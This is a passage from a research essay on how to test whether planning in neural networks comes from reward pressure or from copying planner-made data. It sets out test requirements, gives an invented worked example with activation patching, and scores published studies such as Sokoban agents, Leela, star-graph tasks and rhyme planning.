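Almost every finished commercial model belongs in the bottom row, where all three explanations predict the same thing. The origin claim depends on the second row. If planning appeared in both middle rows, either cause alone would be enough to produce it.

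The third row is hard to test in isolation. A network predicts planned text better if it estimates where the text is heading, so training on planner-made data always rewards looking ahead to some degree. "No need to look ahead" can only mean that the researchers added no further reward for it. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) already provides some evidence for this row. It trained a transformer to predict the behaviour of goal-directed agents in a small grid world. The data had no labels for the agents' subgoals, but probes could read them from the network, with accuracy rising from 30% to about 50% halfway through its layers. Probes alone don't show that the network used this information.

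"Needs both" could mean that reward works only on a model that has seen examples of planning, or only that the model must first have learned basic operations. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) supports at least the second, weaker reading. On synthetic reasoning tasks, later training improved reasoning only when pretraining had established the key basic operations. A basic operation isn't a plan, so a model in the second row should learn its language thoroughly before any reward training. Otherwise, it might fail to plan only because it can't yet write a legal sentence.

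### Requirements for the test

| Requirement | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Data whose maker is known | Planned text slips in unnoticed |
| No planner upstream, including in a judge model that gives the reward | The model learns look-ahead from the judge's preferences |
| Internal causal tests before and after training | Planning that was already there looks new, or readable information passes for a plan |
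| A control reward that needs no look-ahead | Any side effect of further training looks like an effect of the pressure |
| Plans longer than any in the data | The model repeats plans it has seen |
| A constraint no human writer follows | The model reuses a human habit, such as rhyming |
| Several architectures | The reward gets credit for what the network's structure supplied |

The second requirement is the easiest to break by accident. A language model that grades poems has read many poets and may prefer lines that prepare their endings well. A program that checks a fixed rule has no such preferences, but it can still pass on a planner's work if a planner produced the answers it checks against. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on human chess games, then on written-out lines of play, and finally with a reward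 for solving puzzles. The model earned the reward only if each of its moves matched the puzzle's stored solution, which Lichess, the source of the puzzles, finds with a chess engine. On hard puzzles, reward training brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen before, but planners contributed to both the data and the reward. A reward for giving checkmate would avoid using a planner's solutions, because a program can verify checkmate from the rules of chess alone.

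Testing before and after training is now practical for large models too. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes patching between a reward-trained model and the original it came from. While the trained model wrote its answers, the researchers replaced its activations along eight directions they had linked to thinking with the original model's values for the same text. This removed 75% of the gain in accuracy on AIME problems and reduced the number of reflective words from 13.0 to 3.9 per response. Swapping a control set of directions reduced accuracy by 11.7 percentage points less, and the researchers had committed to that comparison before they saw any AIME results. Giving the original model the trained model's activations transferred half of the gain. Nobody seems to have run this kind of test on a planned word yet.

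The requirements for longer plans and unfamiliar constraints matter most when researchers can't remove human text. Suppose a random table pairs "carrot" with "ledger", and a model has to end its second line in "ledger" whenever the first ends in "carrot". No poet has used that table, but the model could still use a general method of aiming for a last word that it had learned from rhymes. Success therefore wouldn't show that the method was new.

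Evidence from longer plans has the same weakness. The agent in *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) learned Sokoban with two boxes from example reasoning that compared at most two candidate plans. After further training on a reward for solving the level, it sometimes considered more than two. It also became more selective about when to write a second plan. Before this training, the first plan had failed in only 32% of the cases where the agent wrote a second one, and afterwards in all of them. These results support the autonomy claim because the agent went beyond its examples, but not the origin claim, because the examples had shown it how to compare plans.

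Researchers must also ensure that the model sometimes receives a reward. Otherwise, its failure to plan is weak evidence about whether reward pressure can produce planning.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented.

A program writes eight-word lines in an artificial language of 50 words. It picks each word at random from the few that may follow the previous one, without regard to where the line will end. A transformer learns the language by ordinary next-token training. Looking ahead wouldn't improve its predictions, because the previous word and the position in the line already contain all the useful information.

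A second program then gives rewards, using a random table that pairs every word with a partner. If the first line ends in "dorn", whose partner is "velu", the second line must end in "velu". The program gives one point if the second line ends in the correct partner and every word in that line is allowed to follow the one before it.

The test needs the rule about which words may follow which, because without it the model could improvise seven words and then end with "velu". If the rule allows only three words before "velu", the model has to prepare by making the seventh word one of those three, and the sixth a word that can come before it.

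The control model starts from the same weights and trains for just as long with the same table. It is rewarded for writing "velu" immediately, on a line of its own, and then continuing with any legal line of eight words. Both models must learn the table, but only the first has to write a line that leads to the partner word.

To look for a plan, the researchers take two first lines with different last words and copy the activations at the line break from one run into the other. They use the same random draws with and without the patch, so any difference comes from the patch. Then they count how often the last word of the eight-word line changes.

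| | Before reward training | After reward training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the last word | 5% | 45% | +40 points |
| Control reward | 5% | 10% | +5 points |

The difference that the researchers can credit to the pressure is

(45 − 5) − (10 − 5) = 35 percentage points.

With 400 test pairs for each model, the 95% interval runs from about 29 to 41 points. This interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test pairs. Two training runs can also turn out differently just because of their random starting weights, so the researchers would have to repeat the whole experiment several times.

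Vocabulary size also matters. With 50 words, a line that ends in a random word has a 2% chance of ending in the right one. If the model writes 16 lines for each prompt, about 28% of prompts produce at least one success to learn from. With 1,000 words, that would fall to 1.6%, and training might never get started.

For the two groups with planner-made data, a different program writes the text. It uses another table to choose the second line's last word from the first line, then searches for a legal route to that word. Suppose patching changes the ending in 40% of cases after control training on this data and in 80% after training with the reward for the last word. The reward then adds 40 percentage points with planned data and 35 without, so its effect hardly depends on whether the data was planned. If it had added 40 points with planned data and none without, the reward would need planned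 examples to have any effect.

### How a leak or a damaging patch would mislead

Suppose that successes are too rare at first, so the team adds 200 correct second lines found by a search program. It adds them after the first patching test, where the result is still 5%. Reward training then strengthens the method in those examples, and the final test result is 45%. The control stays at 10% because its reward never requires that method. The calculation again gives 35 points, and the team attributes all of them to the pressure.

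A clean run without the 200 lines would expose the mistake. If it reached only 12%, the pressure would account for 2 points, and the other 33 would depend on the examples and the reward together. Such a leak is realistic, since developers often fine-tune a model on a few good solutions before reward training, and in the Countdown experiments a little of this fine-tuning made a large difference. Moving the first patching test to after the examples wouldn't fully prevent the mistake, because a model can learn a method but rarely use it until a reward makes it common.

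Filtering the training text can cause a leak too, as with the invented writer who kept only the lines that rhymed.

Damage from the patch is another source of error, because the count above includes every changed ending, even nonsense from a disrupted model. Suppose only 15 of the 45 percentage points are legal lines that end in the partner the copied activations should produce, and the other 30 are broken lines or lines with unrelated endings. If the control's 10% includes 5 points of each kind, counting only the legal lines with the expected partner reduces the difference credited to the pressure from 35 points to 10.

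Nainani and colleagues ran into this problem with Gemma-2-2B. When they suppressed one group of features during a programming task, the model repeated "the" endlessly and wrote no code. This could have counted as planning under their formal criteria, but they labelled such cases "can't say" and left them out of their totals. They also suggest limits on repetition and perplexity to catch broken outputs automatically. Random patches of the same size are another useful check, since their success rate in the Sokoban work was sometimes surprisingly high.

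### Published studies close to this design

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) came closest to a decisive test in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a transformer from scratch on an artificial language with 20 symbols. Its rules expand a symbol into a short string, such as "b" into "dff", or contract the string back into the symbol. A program generated the training text by choosing legal steps at random, with no goal, so the data did not come from a planner.

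The researchers then gave the model long strings to contract to a single symbol. The reward depended only on the final symbol and the format. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time would have taken more than the 256 tokens the model could write. The original model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each, while the model trained with this reward could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

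The rewarded model did so by merging steps. If one rule contracts "ae" to "c" and another contracts "bc" to "a", it could go directly from "bae" to "a" without writing the intermediate "c". The training text contained no such merged steps. They became common only after thousands of updates, and overtook single steps at around update 12,500. This is good evidence that reward can produce new multi-step procedures from unplanned data.

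The model never reliably learned to merge consecutive contractions when its unplanned pretraining data contained few runs of them. Adding more contractions without putting them in sequence didn't help much. Training with reward therefore depended on suitable examples in the pretraining data, though a planner didn't have to write them.

Abdulsalam and colleagues checked every step the model wrote, but they didn't test its activations. They compared reward training with fine-tuning on the model's own successful answers. Both used the same reward signal, so the study had no control reward that could be earned without look-ahead. Merging steps also doesn't amount to planning a later word, and the model might just have memorised useful replacements in this language. To address memorisation, they repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on logic circuits, where the merged steps worked with new variable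 names. This makes memorisation unlikely for Qwen, but Qwen learned from human text, so the distillation confound still applies.

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, ran a two-by-two experiment. (This is Josiah Hanna, not the Hanna who worked with Ameisen.) Their agents moved around a five-by-five grid and earned a reward for visiting the bottom right corner and then the top left. Some agents started with random weights. Others had first learned to imitate an agent that always took the best route to one of the two corners and occasionally changed its destination. In each group, some could also output special symbols that named a destination but had no effect on the grid.

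The pretrained agents with symbols learned fastest. Once trained, they wrote the symbol for the first corner, walked there, then did the same for the second. Pretrained agents without symbols learned slowly, and agents with random weights never learned.

This fits a theorem in the same paper that an agent improving its behaviour starts to "think" (take an action that changes only its own internal state) only if its expected reward is already higher in the new state. So the starting behaviour matters a great deal. But the pretraining data showed optimal routes, and the study had no group pretrained on aimless wandering. The agents with random weights failed, but this is weak evidence against pressure because they almost never received the reward.

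### Scores for the main studies

The table scores the studies on which most claims about learned planning rest, along with the rewrite experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues.

| Study | Planner-made data | Pressure varied | Internal causal test | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | Yes | No | Yes | Existence |
| Sokoban agent | No | No | Yes | Existence and origin |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhymes | Yes | No | Yes | Existence |
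| Rhymes in open models | Yes | No | Yes | Existence, in some models and in weaker forms |
| Artificial task in the myopic-training study | No | Yes | No | Pressure can produce preparation for later tokens |
| Star graph | No, but the answers are correct plans | Yes | No | Neither; it shows when look-ahead is hard to learn |
| R1-Zero | Yes | Partly | No | Neither; reward strengthens written self-correction |
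| Rewrite language | No | Partly | No | Reward can build new written procedures |

Jenner and colleagues used patching on one finished Leela network, which had learned from search results, so their work supports only the existence claim. The same is true of the work on Haiku, which learned from human text instead of search results.

The Sokoban agent supports the origin claim even without a control reward. Bush and colleagues gave it no planned data to copy, and editing its plans changed its route. It is still unclear how much the grid-shaped memory contributed, and a control reward would help show this. One could train the same network to walk to a marked square in an open room and see whether the same edits had any effect.

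The open-model studies, such as *Where's the Plan?* and the work of Hanna and Ameisen, have the same training data problem, and their results vary with the model and the test. Comparing base and instruction-tuned versions doesn't vary the pressure alone, because instruction tuning also changes the data.

In the artificial task, Wu and colleagues fed the network random numbers and cut the training signal from later tokens. Of the studies in the table, this one varies the training pressure most cleanly. Its evidence about the network's internals comes from probes and correlations, and the network stored an intermediate result.

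Newer work has changed the evidence from the star graph. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) kept the graphs the same and varied the training objective. A two-layer network trained to predict the next two tokens at once learned to look up the goal and trace back from it, while one trained only on the next token showed no such pattern. Like the evidence from Xu and colleagues, this comes from mapping the network's attention, not from a causal test.

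Ordinary training can also succeed. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026), standard transformers solved star graphs perfectly when they trained on 50 million examples and had to predict the map as well as the route. Even with this training, they failed on some graphs. The earlier failures are therefore stronger evidence of sparse training signals than of a fixed limit of next-token prediction.

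R1-Zero scores "partly" on pressure because its developers compared the model before and after reward training but had no control reward. Its base model was trained on planned text, and the evidence comes from the model's written output. The rewrite experiment also scores "partly" on pressure because it lacked a control reward, although its data is clean.

No study in the table combines unplanned data, varied pressure and an internal causal test. Extending the rewrite experiment might be the quickest way to get all three. Researchers could add a reward that single steps can satisfy, then patch the activations where the model should be representing the unwritten "c" and see whether the next contraction changes as expected. To meet the full standard for planning, they would also need a task with a distant target, such as the last word of a line.

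### Two objections

Someone could object, with good reason, that no training is free of its designers' choices, so "alone" is a matter of degree. Designers who understand planning gave the Sokoban agent a memory shaped like the board and a reward for each box. Abdulsalam and colleagues, who also understand planning, deliberately made contractions more common in their training text.

The origin claim excludes only planner-made data, though. A recorded solution specifies which way to push each box on a particular level, while a reward of one point for each box on a target does not. The other kinds of help come in degrees, so studies can vary them and report how the planning changes. If the planning survives in a plainer network with a sparser reward, the training pressure explains more of it.

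If reward training amounts to fine-tuning a model on its own successful outputs, as in the theorem by Wang and colleagues, then under a literal reading of the definition, a model that has begun to plan is learning from planner-made data. No reward-trained model could then satisfy the origin claim. The sensible reading is that a model's own outputs don't count as planner-made data if its planning arose during the same training without outside help. AlphaZero's search results do count, because programmers wrote the search.

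The other objection, which is correct, is that failing to rule out copying doesn't show that copying occurred. People who invoke the distillation confound sometimes forget this. A "yes" in the table's column for planner-made data means that a study can't separate copying from pressure, so it doesn't favor either explanation.

The copying explanation also needs positive evidence, which the artificial language could provide. Researchers could have one program write text while planning three words ahead and another while planning six, then train a network on each program's text, keeping everything else the same. If the first network planned three words ahead and the second six, that would be good evidence that the networks get their planning from the data. If both planned equally far ahead, copying would be a poor explanation for how far they plan. The off-plan phrase test could also help by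 showing whether a model drops its target when the writers of its data would have dropped theirs.
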